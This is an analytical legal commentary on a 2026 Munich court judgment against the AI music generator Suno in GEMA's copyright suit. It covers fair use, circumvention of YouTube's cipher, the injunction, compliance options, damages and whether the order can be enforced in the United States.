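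The way Suno had obtained the songs also counted against it. The chamber relied on a 1985 US Supreme Court case in which the magazine *The Nation* had knowingly used a stolen manuscript of President Ford's memoirs. The judge in *Kadrey* had doubted whether a copier's bad faith matters much for fair use, and some American scholars think it should not matter at all. The chamber took a middle position, holding that unlawful acquisition does not rule out fair use but weighs heavily against it under the first factor.

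It then found that Suno had violated section 1201(a) of title 17 of the US Code, which prohibits bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Suno replied that the rolling cipher restricts copying, not access, since anyone can play the songs on YouTube for free. The distinction matters because American law forbids bypassing access controls, but for copy controls it prohibits only dealing in the tools used to bypass them.

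The chamber cited three American decisions that had treated the cipher as an access control. As under German law, it did not require the measure to be unbreakable, and it added that one measure can restrict both access and copying.

Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, examined the same question 18 days later. Dennis Saylor is the federal judge in Massachusetts who is hearing a lawsuit by record companies against Suno, and they wanted to add a claim under section 1201(a). He drew three principles from earlier cases:

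- A measure can control access even if many people have an authorised way in. Film studios encrypt DVDs, and the encryption is an access control even though anyone with a licensed player can watch the film.
- A measure does not control access if another way in is open. A lock on the back door does not protect a house with no lock on the front.
- Using the authorised way in without permission is not circumvention. Someone who logs in with another person's password has not bypassed the password system.

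Free streaming therefore does not settle the matter in Suno's favour. The answer depends on whether YouTube's own player has to get through the cipher to play a song. If it does, the cipher controls access to the song, even though YouTube lets everyone listen. Saylor considered it reasonable to infer that the player has to do this, but said that the inference needed evidence.

He also found it unclear whether the download tools bypass the cipher, decipher it with a key that YouTube issues, or do something in between. He decided only that the companies' claim was plausible enough to proceed.

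The Munich chamber thus treated as established a point that an American judge thought needed more evidence. The difference is partly procedural, because the German judgment lists the bypassing of the cipher among the undisputed facts. But whether a tool "circumvents" a measure under American law is a legal question that depends on technical details, and the chamber did not discuss how Suno's tools worked.

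The court was also inconsistent about Suno's state of mind. It said that Suno had acted in bad faith, then left open whether Suno had made an honest mistake about the law. Later, in explaining the injunction, it said that Suno had knowingly violated section 1201.

None of this decided the fair use question, because the chamber held that the first factor counted against Suno even without the circumvention.

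### Why the chamber granted an injunction

Under American law, a court has discretion over whether to order an infringer to stop, even after infringement is proven. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 ruling in *eBay v MercExchange*, a patent case, courts have used a four-part test to decide. Suno argued that GEMA had not met any part of it and that a German court could not properly exercise this discretion. The chamber replied that German judges also weigh fairness, for example when they refuse a patent injunction because it would be disproportionate.

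1. **Has the claimant suffered irreparable harm?** The chamber said yes, because Suno could not undo the copies and GEMA could not find out how many similar recordings other users had generated.
2. **Would money be enough?** It said no, because damages make up for past use and nobody could predict future outputs. GEMA was willing to sell a licence, but a licence also sets limits on how long, where and how the licensee may use the songs.
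3. **Whom would the order or its absence hurt more?** The composers would suffer more without an order than Suno would with one, since Suno could take a licence.
4. **Would an order harm the public?** It would not, because other music generators would remain available. On fair use, the chamber had already quoted the *Kadrey* judge, who wrote that the idea of licensing bringing AI development to a halt "doesn't pass the straight face test".

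Suno had finished training versions 3.5 and 4, so an American court might also have asked whether there was anything left to stop. The chamber held that a defendant who stops voluntarily must show that the conduct is not reasonably likely to happen again, and Suno had not shown this.

This answer supports the American injunction better than much of what the chamber said about harm. This part of the order forbids copying the songs for training, but the future outputs the chamber worried about come from models Suno has already trained.

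### Where American law stands now

American courts have not yet decided whether Suno's training was fair. The record companies first sued in June 2024 over 560 recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that on 18 August 2026 Judge Saylor allowed the claim about the cipher but refused to let the companies add another 61,026 recordings to the case. Universal and Sony filed a second lawsuit in September over 60,202 recordings. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that they also claim Suno found an indirect way to train its newer v6 models on unlicensed music.

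Suno's defence in that case resembles the one it used in Munich. It admitted using a program called YT-DLP to take training audio from YouTube and pleaded fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the second case until the first produced a fair use ruling. Motions that could lead to that ruling are due by 9 April 2027, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*.

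The record companies cannot repeat GEMA's argument because American copyright in a recording does not cover an imitation made with new sounds. Even a note-for-note Suno version of "Forever Young" would not infringe the rights in Alphaville's recording. The companies argue instead that Suno's outputs compete with the recordings used to train it. The judge in *Kadrey* was open to this kind of argument, but the judge in *Bartz* rejected it, reasoning that copyright does not protect against general competition from new works. The Munich chamber could avoid this disagreement because it had found outputs that copied the songs.

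A lawsuit by the country singer Tony Justice and other independent artists is closer to GEMA's, because it also challenges Suno's outputs. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno* reports that Saylor let that claim go ahead on 20 August, along with one about the cipher. In April, a New York judge had also refused to dismiss Sony's claim that the rival generator Udio bypassed the cipher, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). These decisions mean only that the claims were strong enough to proceed.

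On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit issued the first American appeal ruling on AI training and fair use. It held that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright in the headnotes of Westlaw, a legal database, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law in a court decision. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that ROSS had used material derived from the headnotes to train a search tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions.

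The ROSS ruling helps rightholders because it means that training can fail the fair use test even if the tool returns only passages from court opinions and does not reproduce the headnotes. The Munich ruling, by contrast, depends on the model's outputs. But ROSS competed directly with Westlaw, and its tool was not generative. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) identified both differences before the hearing. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case, although Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

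In April, the same appeal court had refused to stop the company UpCodes from using copyrighted technical standards, and found that use transformative. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, thought the ruling might help AI developers but would be hard to apply to them.

The Munich chamber distinguished training that leads to new works from training that leads to recognisable copies. This distinction fits all of these rulings, but none of them establishes it. The Munich judgment does not bind the Massachusetts court. American rulings are more likely to influence the German case, because if Suno appeals, section 293 will require the German appeal judges to consider how American courts apply fair use by then.

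## What must Suno do, and can the order be enforced?

LG München I's order allows GEMA to enforce the bans on Suno in Germany before the judgment is final if GEMA provides security. To enforce them in the United States, GEMA would need the help of an American court, and that help would be hardest to get for the ban on training.

### What the order forbids

Without GEMA's consent, Suno may not:

- copy the songs in the United States to train a music generator;
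- store them in Germany in the parameters or other data structures of such a model;
- communicate them to the public in Germany by offering the model or an application that uses it;
- copy altered versions of them, or communicate such versions to the public, as it did with the six recordings GEMA submitted.

Suno may not have anyone else do these things either. This matters because an outside provider runs the edge servers in Germany.

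The bans protect the compositions, including parts of them, but not the lyrics. For "Mambo No. 5" they protect only the refrain. They apply whichever recording Suno uses, so it could not delete Alphaville's version of "Forever Young" and train on a cover instead. The order does not protect the rest of GEMA's repertoire.

The bans on training and storage refer to what happened in versions 3.5 and 4, but they may cover other versions too. German courts extend an injunction to later acts that share the essential features of the original infringement. The chamber also accepted fairly open wording so that GEMA would not have to sue again over every further partial use or alteration. A newer model that had memorised "Forever Young" would therefore probably breach the order, but GEMA would have to prove the memorisation and could not simply rely on the findings about version 4.

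The ban on altered versions does not mention Germany, although GEMA's request did. The chamber made clear in its reasons that the ban covers only acts in Germany, so Suno would not breach it by generating a version of "Rasputin" for a user in Texas.

The order does not require Suno to destroy the model or the training files, and GEMA did not ask for that. Suno can keep its old files in the United States, but it would breach the order if it made new copies of the six songs from them for another round of training.

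### How could Suno comply?

The chamber did not prescribe a technical solution. Judged by its reasoning, the main options compare as follows:

| Measure | Training in the US | Storage in Germany | Offer in Germany | Outputs in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a licence from GEMA for all four acts | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Replace the model with one trained without the songs | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies |
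| Move the model off German servers | No effect | Complies | Doubtful | Not enough |
| Move the model and block users in Germany | No effect | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Filter lyrics or outputs | No effect | Not enough | Only if no way to the songs remains | Complies if reliable |

Suno had already tried filtering. It told the court that it reliably blocked users from entering protected lyrics word for word and restricted artist names and audio uploads. It also had a procedure for reporting infringing outputs. GEMA replied that these safeguards were not yet in place when it sued, and that they did nothing about the songs in the model. In February 2025, weeks after GEMA filed its claim, a Reddit user was surprised to get a new error message after entering original lyrics, which gives some support to GEMA's account of the timing.

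GEMA is also right about the limits of filters, at least on the chamber's reasoning. A filter would not satisfy the ban on storage, because it controls only what users can get out of the model and leaves the stored songs in place. Filtering could satisfy the ban on offering the songs, but it would have to be very thorough, because the chamber held that making a work accessible is enough for an infringement, even if nobody accesses it. A filter that recognises only the exact lyrics might miss a misspelt version.

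Suno's statement in April 2026 that it no longer stored parameters in Germany came too late to affect the judgment. If the statement was accurate, Suno had stopped breaching the ban on storage. Suno would have only a weak argument that it had also stopped offering the songs in Germany. The chamber mentioned the German servers when it explained why the offer infringed German law, but it also relied on the access that Suno's interface gives users, and people in Germany would still have that access if the model ran in another country. Playing an output would also still create a temporary copy on a device in Germany.

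Replacing the model would deal with the cause of the infringements, but Suno would have to exclude every recording of the six compositions, including covers, from the new training data. Adjusting the existing parameters might be cheaper, but the parties would then probably argue about whether Suno had removed the songs or only made them harder to retrieve.

A licence would let Suno keep its product as it is, and GEMA had told the court it was willing to grant one. Since the order forbids only acts without GEMA's consent, a licence would satisfy it for all six songs. But Frank Mertens signed no agreement with GEMA about AI rights in the two Alphaville songs, so he might still have a claim, and the record companies could still sue over the recordings.

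### What happens if Suno does not comply?

For each breach of a ban, the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or detain the company's managers for up to six months. GEMA has to apply for these sanctions and show that Suno was at fault. Any fine would go to the state, not to GEMA. Two million subscribers paying at least $10 a month would bring Suno about $20 million a month, so the maximum fine is less than a day's revenue. But the court can fine Suno again if it continues to breach the ban.

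Provisional enforcement allows GEMA to act before the judgment is final, against the following security:

| Part of the order | Security |
|---|---|
| Each of the four bans | €150,000 |
| Disclosure and liability for damages | €70,000 |
| Newspaper notice | €10,000 |
| Legal fees and court costs | 110% of the amount GEMA enforces |

GEMA can choose which bans to enforce. Enforcing all four would require €600,000 in security, while enforcing only the ban on outputs would require €150,000. The security for the newspaper notice has little practical use, because GEMA may publish the notice only after the judgment becomes final.

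The security protects Suno in case a higher court overturns the judgment. If that happens, German procedural law requires a party that enforced the judgment early to compensate the other side for the resulting loss, even if it was not at fault. The security does not cap this liability. If GEMA forced Suno to take its generator offline in Germany for a year and then lost on appeal, GEMA could owe far more than €150,000. This gives GEMA a reason to wait, or to start with the ban on outputs, which Suno could obey without closing the service.

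Suno said after the ruling that it was considering an appeal. A party has one month from receiving the full judgment to appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court. An appeal does not automatically stop provisional enforcement, so Suno would have to ask the higher court to suspend it.

### What Suno must disclose

The orders on disclosure and damages cover only the works in which Mertens had no part: "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and the "Mambo No. 5" refrain.

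Suno must give GEMA an orderly list showing how many infringements it committed, how much of each work it used and what revenue it earned from them. For the acts in Germany, the list starts on 1 July 2023. Suno released its first test version that month. There is no start date for the training in the United States. Suno says it began collecting the songs in the first half of 2023, so if the July date had also applied to training, it might not have had to account for its earliest downloads.

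The chamber saw no sign that compiling this information would be too much work. Counting the downloads should be simple, but counting the outputs could be difficult. Suno could search its stored prompts for the original lyrics, but it would need to compare melodies to find versions with different words. If Suno refuses to provide the information, the court can impose coercive fines of up to €25,000 each. The €250,000 limit applies only to breaches of the bans.

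To order disclosure about the American training, the chamber first had to find a legal basis. Parties in the United States obtain such information through discovery, a procedure in which each side must hand over relevant documents, while parties in Germany rely mainly on rights to information in the substantive law. In this case the procedure was German and the substantive law American, so GEMA would have had no right to disclosure, although it would have had one in a purely German or a purely American case. Suno argued that the law required this result. The chamber closed the gap by applying the German duty of good faith by analogy.

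### How much would Suno owe?

The court found Suno liable for damages but did not set an amount. GEMA cannot calculate its claim until Suno discloses the relevant figures, and it will have to sue again if the two sides cannot agree on a sum.

For the acts in Germany, Suno is liable only if it was at fault. It denied knowing about any memorisation in its model, but the chamber found that it had known and had been at least negligent. Section 97(2) of the Copyright Act offers three ways to calculate the amount:

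1. GEMA's actual loss, including lost profit.
2. The profit Suno made from the infringement.
3. The fee that reasonable parties would have agreed for permission, known as a notional licence.

The notional licence is probably the most practical way to calculate damages. To prove its actual loss, GEMA would have to show how many people used Suno instead of buying or streaming the songs. To claim Suno's profit, it would have to work out how much of that profit came from four songs among millions of recordings. The court can estimate the price of a notional licence, and it does not matter whether Suno would really have bought one.

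GEMA proposed a price in 2024, when it published a licensing model under which AI providers would pay 30% of their net income. One way to apply this to individual songs is:

fee = 30% × net income × share of the income attributed to the songs

Suppose Suno's net income was $240 million a year, the amount two million subscriptions at $10 a month would bring in. If it had trained on five million recordings and each counted equally, the fee for the four works would be less than $60 a year. GEMA could object that the recordings shouldn't count equally, because the model memorised these works but kept no copy of most recordings. If the fee were based on outputs instead, and one in 10,000 generated songs was a version of one of the four works, it would be $7,200 a year.

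The figures for income, recordings and outputs are only illustrative, and the German part of the claim would not include worldwide income. Still, they suggest that the amount at stake for four works may be small if a court uses a revenue share. A court might instead set a separate fee for each famous song, which could make the total much higher. Suno would also point out that GEMA's request for 30% does not show that anyone has agreed to pay it.

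Actual deals would be better evidence, but their prices are not public. Warner Music settled its lawsuit against Suno in November 2025 and agreed to license its music. According to Reed Smith (2026), GEMA launched a licensed data set for AI developers, called PLAI, on 23 July 2026, eight days before the ruling. It contains about 178,000 sound files in more than 60 genres, which come with metadata and the rights in both the compositions and the recordings. It already had one customer.

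PLAI shows that developers can buy licensed training music, though on a much smaller scale than the millions of recordings Suno used. It is weaker evidence of what Suno should have paid. A notional licence reflects the value of the use when the infringement took place, and Suno collected its data two to three years before PLAI existed. A price for training data also does not cover generating recognisable versions of hit songs, which Suno let users do.

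American law governs the damages for training and does not require fault. A copyright owner can claim its actual loss together with the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages, which a court sets within a fixed range without proof of loss. The range is normally $750 to $30,000 per work, but the upper limit rises to $150,000 for wilful infringement. The maximum for four works would be $600,000. GEMA has not asked for statutory damages, and they are generally available only if the owner registered the work with the US Copyright Office in time.

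Suno must also pay €5,049.70 for GEMA's warning letter, based on a dispute value of €600,000, plus interest from 30 July 2025. Suno had complained that the letter was too superficial for it to trace the alleged infringements. The chamber replied that the letter listed the songs and linked to the generated recordings, and that Suno could have asked about anything unclear. Suno must also pay all the costs of the lawsuit, although GEMA lost on the right of making available.

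Once the judgment is final, GEMA has six weeks to publish the orders against Suno in a weekend edition of the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, in a quarter-page notice on page 3 of the business section. Suno thought the case had already received enough publicity. The chamber considered the notice justified because the ruling matters to every author whose work developers have used to train AI models.

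### Can GEMA enforce the order in the United States?

Germany can enforce the judgment in the United States only with American consent. Ralf Weigand, the chairman of GEMA's supervisory board, therefore goes too far when he says in GEMA's statement on the ruling that "we can now enforce our rights in countries including the United States".

A German court can still fine Suno for breaching the ban on training in the United States. GEMA could collect the fine for the state from any assets Suno has in Germany, such as money a payment company there owes it. EU rules also help with enforcement in other member states. Proving the breach would be harder, because GEMA cannot see what Suno copies in the United States, and a new output that resembles "Atemlos" might come from a model trained before the order.

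To enforce the judgment against assets in the United States, GEMA would need an American court to recognise it. No treaty between the two countries requires this, and the Hague convention on foreign judgments excludes intellectual property, so recognition depends mainly on state law. Most states have statutes for recognising final foreign money judgments, but these do not cover fines or injunctions. An American court could recognise the ban on training as a matter of comity, but it would have little reason to let a German court supervise what a company does on American servers.

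GEMA would have a better chance of enforcing an award of damages, once a court had set the amount and the decision was final. Suno could then object that the German court lacked jurisdiction. That objection would be much stronger for the training than for the service Suno offered to customers in Germany.

Suno could also argue that recognition would violate American public policy. In 2007 the federal appeals court in New York considered a similar objection in *Louis Féraud v Viewfinder*. French fashion houses wanted to enforce French judgments against an American website that had published photographs of their shows. The appeals court sent the case back because the lower court had not properly examined whether American law would have protected the website, particularly through fair use.

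GEMA could answer that the Munich chamber, unlike the French court, had applied fair use. But before the German case is over, Judge Saylor in Massachusetts may decide whether Suno's training was fair use. If he rules for Suno, GEMA would be asking an American court to enforce a German interpretation of American law that a federal judge had rejected in a case involving Suno. GEMA would therefore be safer if the damages for Germany and for the American training were calculated separately, so that it could still enforce the German part.
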